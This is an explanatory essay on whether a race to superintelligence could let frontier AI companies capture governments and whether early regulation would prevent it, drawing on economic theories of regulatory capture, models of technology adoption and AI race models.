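# Could a race to superintelligence let AI companies capture governments, and would earlier regulation prevent it?

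## What capture means and how the argument runs

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, with American railways, trucking and broadcasting in mind. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to frontier AI companies, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

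The fear is that governments may no longer be free to regulate AI companies, even if they want to, once the companies matter to national security and a rival state seems close behind. This would go beyond ordinary lobbying. On this view, firm rules introduced earlier could have preserved that freedom. The argument has several causal steps, and any of them may fail.

### The basic terms

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives a strict definition of regulatory capture. Regulation must move repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The book's closest example to a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former US agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. Critics in Congress accused it of protecting existing airlines, but even in this case, Carpenter and Moss write,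 proof that the airlines caused the policy remains elusive.

State capture is the same loss of independence across a government's policy as a whole. The term goes back to studies of post-communist economies such as Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day*, a World Bank paper on firms that shaped the basic rules of the economy in their own favour. *Varieties of state capture* (Ismail, 2025) gives a later example from South Africa, where President Jacob Zuma and his ministers put loyal people in charge of the tax service, the prosecutors and the state electricity company while his business associates, the Gupta brothers, gained influence over the state.

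A race is competition in which each side believes that reaching superintelligence second would be a grave loss. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a US example, a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but a government that wrongly believes it is in a race may still treat its own safety rules as a disadvantage.

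Security entanglement is mutual dependence between AI companies and a state's military and intelligence services. For example, an air force might plan its missions with one company's model while the company relies on the air force for revenue and political protection.

Early regulation means binding rules adopted before the industry has the political power to block or rewrite them. A law that makes AI developers report dangerous capabilities is early if it passes while they have few allies in the legislature, and late if the same law passes after they have gained many. Anyone testing whether early regulation prevents capture has to measure the industry's power separately from whether the rule succeeds. Otherwise every failed rule could be classed as late, and no failure could count as evidence against acting early.

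### Weak rules, exclusive rules and influence without bribes

Capture can produce two opposite results. In one, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, the industry gets rules weakened, left unenforced or abolished. A common method is preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state or provincial rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two US banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and savings institutions they supervised.

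The other result is more regulation, of a kind that keeps competitors out by imposing costs only established companies can afford. A large AI company might favour an expensive licensing scheme for this reason, yet lobby against liability for the harm its models do. Counting rules therefore cannot show whether capture has taken place.

Capture does not require bribery. In *State Capture Matters*, the Washington-based development non-profit Results for Development (R4D) defines state capture as undue influence over laws, policies and institutions at society's expense. This is broader than the abuse of public office for private gain. An industry can threaten a regulator with political or legal retaliation. Officials who deal with the same companies for years may also adopt the companies' way of seeing a problem, which Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture. Ismail describes how anti-corruption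 reforms in South Korea pushed Samsung from bribery towards influencing the laws on corporate governance, taxation and inheritance.

Expertise is probably the most relevant channel for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) illustrates it with California's 2018 consumer privacy act. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. They relied partly on wording and advice from industry lobbyists, who softened the requirements. Large firms could absorb the remaining costs more easily than small ones. Legislators needed technical advice that the companies could provide, and Dickinson does not accuse anyone of bad faith.

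This kind of influence is hard to tell apart from ordinary politics, so the standard of proof matters. Carpenter and Moss say that a claim of capture must give an account of the public interest that critics could dispute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. When large textile firms stopped opposing US limits on cotton dust, the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the firms stopped.

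Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a government that drops an AI safety rule out of sincere fear of a rival, with no push from the companies, may have made a mistake but has not been captured. It could be capture if the companies deliberately spread that fear to escape regulation. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation that voters repeatedly approve is less likely to qualify as capture than deregulation by an agency that drifts from its legal duties.

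Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, but less than it should. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system. If the argument about superintelligence is right, capture would be near the strong end and affect more than one agency.

### The argument in five links

1. A rival turns speed into a security goal. Officials come to regard delay as a danger to the country, so a safety rule that costs time looks dangerous too.
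2. The state comes to depend on a few companies. Its military and intelligence services build their work around models that hardly anyone else can supply.
3. The companies gain money, access and control of information. They can pay for lobbyists and for super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Their staff advise officials or become officials, and the government learns what the models can do largely from the firms that sell them.
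4. Governments drop or soften rules.
5. The companies grow further, which makes the loss of independence hard to reverse.

Persuasive AI could strengthen links 3 to 5. A company with such a system might win over officials, turn public opinion against a proposed law, or defend its position once the law is gone. Early regulation is meant to take effect before link 3, while the industry still lacks the means to resist it.

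Different writers argue for different parts of this chain. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, concentrates on the first four links. It argued in 2025 that portraying AI as an arms race between the United States and China wins AI companies state support and lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the nation. In its view, this makes the companies too strategically important to fail, as well as too big. It also says the arms-race argument was once used mainly to resist regulation and is now used to justify public investment and subsidies as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) likewise argues that the belief that deregulation brings security comes from the interests that benefit from it. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) adds that lawmakers must learn what rules AI needs before the industry is strong enough to stop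 them.

The main source on the question of reversal is *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Barnett asks whether governments that later decided to restrain advanced AI still could. The regime he has in mind would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and confine AI chips to monitored data centres. He lists fifteen ways states could lose that option and sorts them by how hard each would be to undo.

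| Barnett's rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability from longer running time; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can run without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
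| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI company influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Company influence falls in the mildest class, although Barnett expects the companies to grow more powerful, lobby against restraint and possibly use their own AI for propaganda. The rating makes sense because a new government can shut lobbyists out, whereas nobody can prove to a rival state that every copy of a trained model has been deleted. By itself, the rating is evidence against link 5.

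Barnett also maps how the pathways affect one another. Company influence worsens society's dependence on AI, which he rates as difficult to reverse. That dependence worsens the development and release of catastrophically dangerous models, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. If link 5 is true, this indirect route to a point of no return is the more likely one, because an election might end the influence but the models and habits that spread in the meantime would remain. Barnett recommends early action in any case, because no one can tell in advance where the points of no return lie. His measures, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, aim to keep restraint possible in general rather than to remedy capture in particular.

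### Two rival readings

One rival reading is state control, in which governments and AI companies are still entangled but the government directs the companies, by law or by pressure. A state that depends on a company for its defence has a strong reason to command it, and the US government has already used coercion against AI companies. The AI Now Institute, though concerned about industry influence, expected the Trump administration to want companies to act more in line with the state's interests. It also noted that the security argument can hurt companies, since export controls closed a large market to chip makers such as Nvidia.

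Contracts and friendly speeches are equally consistent with companies capturing a government and a government controlling companies. Conflicts are more informative because they show who gives way when a company and a government want different things. Some cases may fit neither description neatly. R4D notes that many scholars now count state actors among the possible captors, and officials and companies could also enrich each other at the public's expense without any conflict between them.

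The other rival reading is that early regulation would itself cause capture, of the entry-barrier kind, and sooner than the race would. Dickinson argues that laws written for a specific new technology tend to entrench the companies already in the market, because legislators know too little and must ask those companies for help. He would leave AI mostly to general law, such as the rules on fraud, contract and liability for harm, which courts can adapt as cases arise. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, adds that safety advocates and established firms can form sincere alliances and still support rules that weigh most heavily on small companies and newcomers.

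The longer lawmakers wait, the better they understand what to regulate, but the more power the companies have over the result. The disagreement is about which of these grows faster. Dickinson's objection is weaker against some rules than others. A duty that binds only the few largest developers costs a small newcomer little, though those developers may still have proposed its wording.

### What would count for and against each link

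Some evidence of capture should be available. Ismail finds that where institutions are strong, capture has to work through appointments and formal rule changes, which leave traces, and that in democracies the press and civil society can expose them. A gradual change in how officials think leaves fewer traces.

| Step | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed becomes a security goal | Officials reject a safety rule and give a rival's progress as the reason | Rival governments agree to slow down |
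| 2. The state depends on a few companies | A military service accepts terms it had refused because no other model will do | Services change suppliers within months or run their own models |
| 3. Companies gain money, access and control of information | Company wording turns up in bills, and officials cannot check company claims about the models | Lawmakers vote against the companies despite heavy spending, and public bodies test the models themselves |
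| 4. Governments drop or soften rules | A rule changes as the companies asked, after documented pressure from them | The rule survives the pressure, or the government had settled on the change before the companies acted |
| 5. The loss is hard to reverse | A new government tries to restore the rule and the industry defeats it | A legislature restores the rule soon after an election or scandal |
| Persuasive AI strengthens links 3 to 5 | AI messages change views on AI policy for months, and opponents cannot match them | The effect fades quickly, or opponents use the same tools equally well |
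| Early regulation prevents capture | Rules from the industry's weak years stay strict once it is strong | The industry gets them repealed anyway, or they drive out its smaller competitors |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest, so governments could slow down together without goodwill. The observations on reversal need more care because a single repeal or restoration may be temporary. Ismail finds that economic crises can force captured leaders out of office, but that the conditions that led to capture seldom change.

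Links 3 and 4 could hold without links 1 and 2, because rich industries lobby and sometimes win even without a foreign rival. To blame the race, one would have to show that it adds to the companies' influence. For example, AI companies might defeat rules that equally rich industries without a security role fail to defeat, or the same companies might have more success in countries that believe they are racing than in countries that do not.

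## Formal models of capture and of when to regulate

Two bodies of economic theory are relevant to the argument. One, which began in the 1960s, explains how an industry gains influence over the officials who regulate it. The other, which is newer, concerns how fast a society should adopt a technology whose harms it does not yet understand. Callander combines the two in his account of AI. None of these models includes a rival state, so any conclusions about a race drawn from them are inferences.

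### How a small industry outweighs the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each a year and save 300 million people $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying against it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to support it for $20. People would also get the $20 whether or not they helped, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. The companies can free-ride on one another too, but each can easily see whether the other four are paying their share.

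The Chicago economist George Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact producer groups organise more successfully than consumers, according to a retrospective in ProMarket (2021). He applied it to regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" because the industry wants it. An industry can use the state's power to coerce people, which no company lawfully has, to obtain cash subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures that hold back rival products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer limits on competitors to cash, because a subsidy would soon attract new firms to share it.

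In return for these favours, industries give political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions or help with fund-raising. If a politician refuses ten large industries, each will campaign to elect someone more obliging. The voters who bear the cost seldom unite, because each favour costs a voter too little to be worth learning about.

Stigler's main example was the US limit on oil imports in the 1960s, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. The government defended the limit as a way to secure domestic supply in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served the same purpose more cheaply, because the treasury would have received the profits that went to the refiners. His reply suggests a test for AI policy. If a government favours AI companies in the name of security, and a cheaper measure would provide equal security, the companies' influence becomes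 a more plausible explanation for the policy.

The evidence in the article is mixed. Stigler predicted that American states in the early 1930s would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where trucks that competed with them by serving two or more stations were allowed to carry only half the load of trucks that served one.

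In a second test, Stigler studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists. He called the results not robust, and more than half the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. But veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with many such farmers. This suggests that an industry's success depends partly on whether its opponents are organised too. AI companies face some organised opponents, such as publishers, but people worried about a catastrophe are as scattered as Stigler's oil consumers.

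Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in the theory and the research behind it. A critic writing in ProMarket fifty years after Stigler's article thought its best-known claim went too far. Stigler did acknowledge some limits on what an industry gets. Political influence depends on the number of firms as well as their sales, so small firms receive more than the market would give them. For example, the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. This is some evidence against the view that regulation always favours the biggest companies, although firms that don't exist yet have no votes or lobbyists to influence politicians.

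### Why politicians stop short of full capture

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, made the theory less absolute in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician who sets the price of a product needs support from both the industry and voters to stay in office. Setting the price slightly below the level that maximizes the industry's profit costs the industry almost nothing, because profit barely changes near its peak, but it pleases consumers. The politician will therefore choose a lower price than the industry would. The politician's best price is the one at which a slight increase would lose as much support among voters as it gained from the industry.

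Applied to AI safety, Peltzman's model predicts weakened rules more often than no rules at all. AI companies that have already defeated the costly rules gain little from abolishing one that costs them little, such as a duty to report serious accidents, and voters might notice its loss. The model also predicts that a scandal or an accident will shift policy towards the public, because voters then care more. If voters fear a rival state, policy could shift towards the companies without any lobbying, which would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard.

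Peltzman later pointed out that rules with real benefits can still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of his examples. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small ones, and many small American banks closed because of the costs of the 2010 financial reforms.

### A regulator who hides what it knows

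*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) centers on what regulators know, which Stigler and Peltzman had paid little attention to. It models a company, the agency that oversees it, and Congress, which sets the terms on which the company operates.

The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. If the country cannot do without the product, Congress must pay enough to keep even a high-cost company running. A low-cost company can then pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It can hide that proof and tell Congress that the search failed, but it cannot forge proof. If the agency finds that costs are low, the company would gain by paying it to hide the proof.

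Laffont and Tirole list favours that companies can offer regulators besides bribes: future jobs, friendship, campaign money for politicians with power over the agency, and not criticising the agency in public. Such favours cost the company more than they are worth to the official. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, add that companies may prefer jobs to bribes because hiring former regulators is public and shows current regulators that the company rewards leniency.

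Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for evidence. If *c* is what it costs the company to give an official $1 of benefit, the reward has to satisfy

reward × c ≥ rent.

For example, if silence is worth $100 million to the company and *c* is $2, a reward of $50 million is enough. Rewards cost public money, so Congress also reduces the rent itself by using contracts that reimburse more of what the company spends. The company then has less to hide, but also less reason to cut costs. In the main version of the model, these measures prevent any favours from changing hands, although the threat of favours still makes regulation more expensive. An absence of visible favours is therefore weak evidence that companies have no influence.

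For AI, the agency could be a public body that tests models, and the rent could be what a company saves by avoiding a safety rule. Two of Laffont and Tirole's results then matter.

Influence over the agency is most useful to groups that benefit when Congress knows less, because the only favour the agency can offer is to withhold information. A company can use that influence to conceal a dangerous capability, but a campaign group cannot use it to get the capability disclosed. Groups with opposing aims may even both benefit when Congress is badly informed. In one version of the model, environmentalists want a polluting factory to produce less, which it does when Congress lacks information, and the factory's rent rises as the environmentalists become better organised.

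The other result is that the company has no reason to buy silence if Congress can manage without it. Congress can then offer terms that only a low-cost company would accept and let a high-cost one close, so posing as a high-cost company earns nothing. A government that has built its military planning around one company's models cannot easily threaten to let that company close. The state's dependence in link 2 would therefore strengthen the company's influence in link 3, unless several companies sold comparable models.

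Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress serves the public, which they call an oversimplification. Their model therefore fits regulatory capture, in which an honest legislature oversees an agency that may not be honest, better than it fits state capture. They suggest that if no branch of government is reliable, it may be better to limit the regulators' authority in advance.

### Callander's race between knowledge and power

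All these theories treat the industry as fixed. Callander considers one that is still growing, and warns that lawmakers must learn the right rules before the industry can block them. With an old and stable technology, he writes, lawmakers could impose the best rules at the outset. With AI they learn mostly by watching people use it, so the growth they learn from also strengthens the industry.

According to Callander, an industry's political strength depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, whether those votes are where the electoral system gives them the most weight, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money the industry has. A large market therefore does not translate directly into political strength. Frontier AI companies have a great deal of money, but they employ few people for their size, and those people live in a few cities. Money may still be enough. Callander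 points to the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

Waiting to regulate can also lead an industry to settle on worse technology. The first companies in a market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Callander expects later entrants to copy the leaders' approach so that such standards cannot shut them out. A safer design might then never get a proper trial. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, raises a similar concern about designs that become too entrenched to replace. He mentions nuclear power, where military needs took priority over safety and efficiency in the choice of reactors.

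Callander makes this case in words, without equations or data. He leaves open how quickly political power grows and how quickly policymakers learn. Other economists have modelled the learning in more detail, but they leave out the politics.

### How governments learn about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and the damage it does rises with its capabilities. If it causes a disaster, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the new technology as time passes, regardless of how much they use it.

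A planner who serves the public should then adopt the technology gradually. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, so the planner can allow more sectors to use it, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years before the disaster. They also assume that half of the sectors using it could not switch back. Under these assumptions, the chance of harm falls only to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 8% after twenty, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

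If the technology improves faster, the best path is even slower, with adoption taking almost 60 years. Faster improvement increases the potential damage, and a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are so large. This result holds when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. A race between states would push them to move faster in both cases.

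In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with sector-specific taxes, or with a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Their planner stays in charge throughout, but a restriction lasting 40 years would have to survive ten US presidential elections while the industry it restricted grew richer. If Callander is right about politics, the policy could fail long before the learning was complete.

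Gans changes the assumption about learning. In his main model, the government discovers harm only if people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that harmful AI also does damage of 4 in each period, and that the government values the second period at 90% of the first. Without any learning, the government should reject AI if the chance of harm is above 25%. If a full period of use reveals the truth, and the government can then stop, it should accept a chance of up to about 39%, risking a loss in the first period to learn whether to continue in the second.

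This argument for speed depends on being able to reverse adoption. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still gain from a limited trial. He also finds that what he calls lab learning, the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman assume, gives no reason to hurry and favours delay for an optimistic government that cannot reverse adoption.

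Which assumption suits AI depends on the harm. Gans thinks that laboratory tests can find a product's direct effects but miss those that appear once people adapt to it. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions of people use it. A model's ability to help build a weapon is closer to a direct effect, so testers could look for it before release. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning from use is a poor method for irreversible harms, the kind people fear from superintelligence.

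Several proposals depend on the power to act later. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled test, then use the test results to decide on public release or withdrawal. In another paper, Gans finds that legal liability for harm works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. Callander's concern applies to both proposals, since a strong industry could block a withdrawal or obtain a law that limits its liability. Liability may hold up better where the law already provides for it, because companies would have to change the law to escape it.

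Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, consider the possibility that a regulator will not learn about harm by waiting or by observing use, because the companies hold that information. The regulator must decide whether to approve an innovation from which the companies hope to profit. Callander and Li show that more competition makes it harder for her to get the information she needs. As the number of companies grows, they become less likely to persuade her to approve the innovation. If the same holds for frontier AI, a race among companies would leave governments with less information as well as less time.

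### An illustration of the timing problem

A small calculation can put Callander's argument into numbers. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let *t* be the number of years a legislature waits. Suppose the chance that it knows the right rule by then is 1 − exp(−kt), where *k* is the speed of learning. Suppose the chance that it can still pass the rule is 1 − gt, where *g* is the speed at which the industry gains power. If the two are independent, the chance of success is their product:

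success = (1 − exp(−kt)) × (1 − gt)

With k = 0.5, the legislature has a 39% chance of knowing the right rule after one year and 63% after two. With g = 0.2, it loses a fifth of its original power each year. The chance of success is zero at the start, because the legislature knows nothing yet, and zero again after five years, because it has no power left. The chance is highest, at 0.38, after about 1.9 years.

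| Case | k | g | Best moment (years) | Success at the best moment | Success after 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Race doubles the growth of power | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Race doubles power growth and learning | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Learning alone doubles | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The best achievable chance of success depends only on the ratio of *k* to *g*, so in this illustration a race lowers it only by speeding up the industry's power more than it speeds up learning. If both double, the legislature has the same best chance as before but must act in half the time. If it keeps to its old timetable, its chance falls from 0.38 to 0.20 despite the faster learning (last column). Legislatures rarely speed up just because an industry has, so a race might do harm even when learning speeds up as much as the industry's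 power does.

Which row applies depends partly on how governments learn. If they learn from the use of AI, as Gans supposes, they learn faster when a race spreads AI faster, and the third row may be close to the truth. If they learn as time passes, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the race raises only *g* and the second row applies.

The same distinction matters for proposals to slow AI down, because a slowdown helps most when people use the time to learn. A slowdown that halved both *k* and *g* would give the legislature about 3.8 years instead of 1.9 but leave its chance of success at 0.38. If research and testing continued at the old pace while the industry's power grew half as fast, the chance would rise to 0.54.

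Some rules also take less knowledge to design than others. A legislature can design an accident-reporting duty sooner than a detailed safety standard, which amounts to a higher *k* for the reporting duty. Early regulation is therefore more promising for simple duties than for technical requirements.

### What the models leave out

In the illustration, the legislature's power can only decline, but voters can turn against an industry. Stigler noted that some industries, such as whiskey makers, bear heavy taxes they never wanted. According to Laffont and Tirole, economists in the 1970s stopped expecting business always to win, partly because powerful consumer groups had emerged. An AI accident or mass layoffs could restore a legislature's power within weeks. Waiting would then be less dangerous than Callander suggests, provided the country could recover from the harm.

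The calculation also stops when the rule becomes law, but the industry keeps growing and may later get the rule repealed or left unenforced. Early regulation prevents capture only if repealing a law is harder than blocking a new one. It often is, because a repeal bill must pass through the same committees and votes as any other bill. A president's order lacks that protection because the next president can revoke it.

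The models also mostly leave out state control, although Stigler described the state as a possible threat to every industry as well as a resource. If officials gained new legal powers over AI companies as the industry grew, the chance of passing a rule might rise over time. But a government with that much control might use it to demand faster development.

Finally, most of these models treat the industry as a single actor. But in Stigler's account, railways fought truckers, and AI companies also disagree with one another, for example over whether developers should be free to publish their AI models. Callander hopes that such divisions will weaken the industry politically and lead rival companies to reveal what they know while lobbying. This seems to conflict with his finding with Li that competition makes information harder to obtain. Both can be true if rivals expose one another's weaknesses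 but keep quiet about dangers common to all their products. Divisions would then make it easier to regulate matters on which the companies differ, but not the risks they share.

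## How a rival weakens the case for rules: race models and scenarios

A national law binds only the companies in one country, so a government that fears a foreign company may doubt a rule it would otherwise support. Researchers have studied this problem with models of racing developers, models of competing governments and written scenarios.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

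A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities vary by only 0.2 and a small one if they vary by 10.

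Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

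s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger role for skill increases it.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up can no longer gain by cutting further. Its safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.3, so it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

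For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close behind has a reason to gamble. The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many others.

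The result about knowledge complicates the case for one popular kind of early rule, requiring companies to disclose what their models can do. Rivals could learn from public disclosures how close they are. Reporting only to a regulator avoids that problem, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### Adding a government to the model

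The model contains only developers. Applying it to governments requires adding a regulator that can set a minimum safety level for some developers, and a way for developers to influence that regulator.

For example, suppose two American companies have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and a US law requires complete safety. Their scores fall to 0.5 and 0.2. If they are the only companies in the race, the stronger one still wins and no disaster follows. But if a Chinese company with a capability of 1.2 joins the race and sets its safety at 0.5, it scores 0.7, beats both American companies and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

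Companies could influence the regulator by changing what officials believe about the rival. If a government chose its safety rules by the formula for known capabilities, it would halve its precautions if it learned that its lead was half as large as it had thought, or that the rival was twice as hostile. Companies that dislike the rules therefore have a motive to understate the lead and exaggerate the hostility, much as some American politicians exaggerated the Soviet "missile gap" during the Cold War. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticizes companies' use of the race story much as the AI Now Institute does, and that he sees no real race between the United States and China yet.

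In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues replace the developers with two states. Each state either pauses or races. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The choice depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and the harm from losing control of it. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows that harm to outweigh anything a state could gain by winning.

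If both states consider the danger great enough, both pause. If they consider it small and are almost level, both race. Between these extremes, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as fear of losing control spreads. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

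This model doesn't include companies either, but its states decide whether to race based on the downsides they expect. If a company convinced officials that AI was easy to control, a state that would otherwise have paused could decide to race.

### When governments compete over rules

A company can use one country's rules against another's even when neither country is a military threat. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats AI law as a game in which governments compete for advantage and companies exploit the differences between their rules.

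A ProMarket article describes a sequence in which a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. The government then tightens enforcement or tolerates some evasion, and companies may finally leave, as Google and Meta left China over censorship.

Internationally, they see four possible outcomes:

- Many national regimes coexist, and governments tolerate some evasion.
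- Governments harmonise their rules by treaty or mutual recognition.
- One powerful jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the European Union required them.
- Each country insists on its own regime, so companies have to build separate products or abandon markets.

Lancieri and colleagues predict a version of the last outcome, which they call strategic fragmentation. Governments would insist on their own rules for what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate only where it benefits them. The researchers think a global regime or a worldwide spread of the EU's rules is unlikely in the short to medium term, because AI is too closely tied to geopolitical competition.

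Lancieri and colleagues argue that companies can influence governments by threatening to take their products elsewhere, which the race models leave out. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But different rules in different countries would also deprive companies of a single large market, and if governments impose such rules over the companies' objections, that would be evidence against capture. Lancieri and colleagues worry more that governments everywhere will settle on weak rules that suit the companies. Weak rules wouldn't necessarily show capture, though, since in their framework a government may decline to regulate because companies have captured it, because it sees little harm, or because enforcement costs too much.

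### Is a lead worth the rules?

Abiri describes dropping safety rules in a race as a bet that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than avoiding any risk that oversight would prevent. He argues that this bet makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

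Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing Stanford University's measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a test of mathematics problems, the gap shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, openly released models, researchers who change jobs, and Chinese companies' success in working around limits on chip exports.

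Some of the narrowing may come from the tests, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will score alike even if one is much better at harder work. The figures are also old. In late 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best openly released models were Chinese and some months behind. Leading companies also had stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models cannot show how large the lead is.

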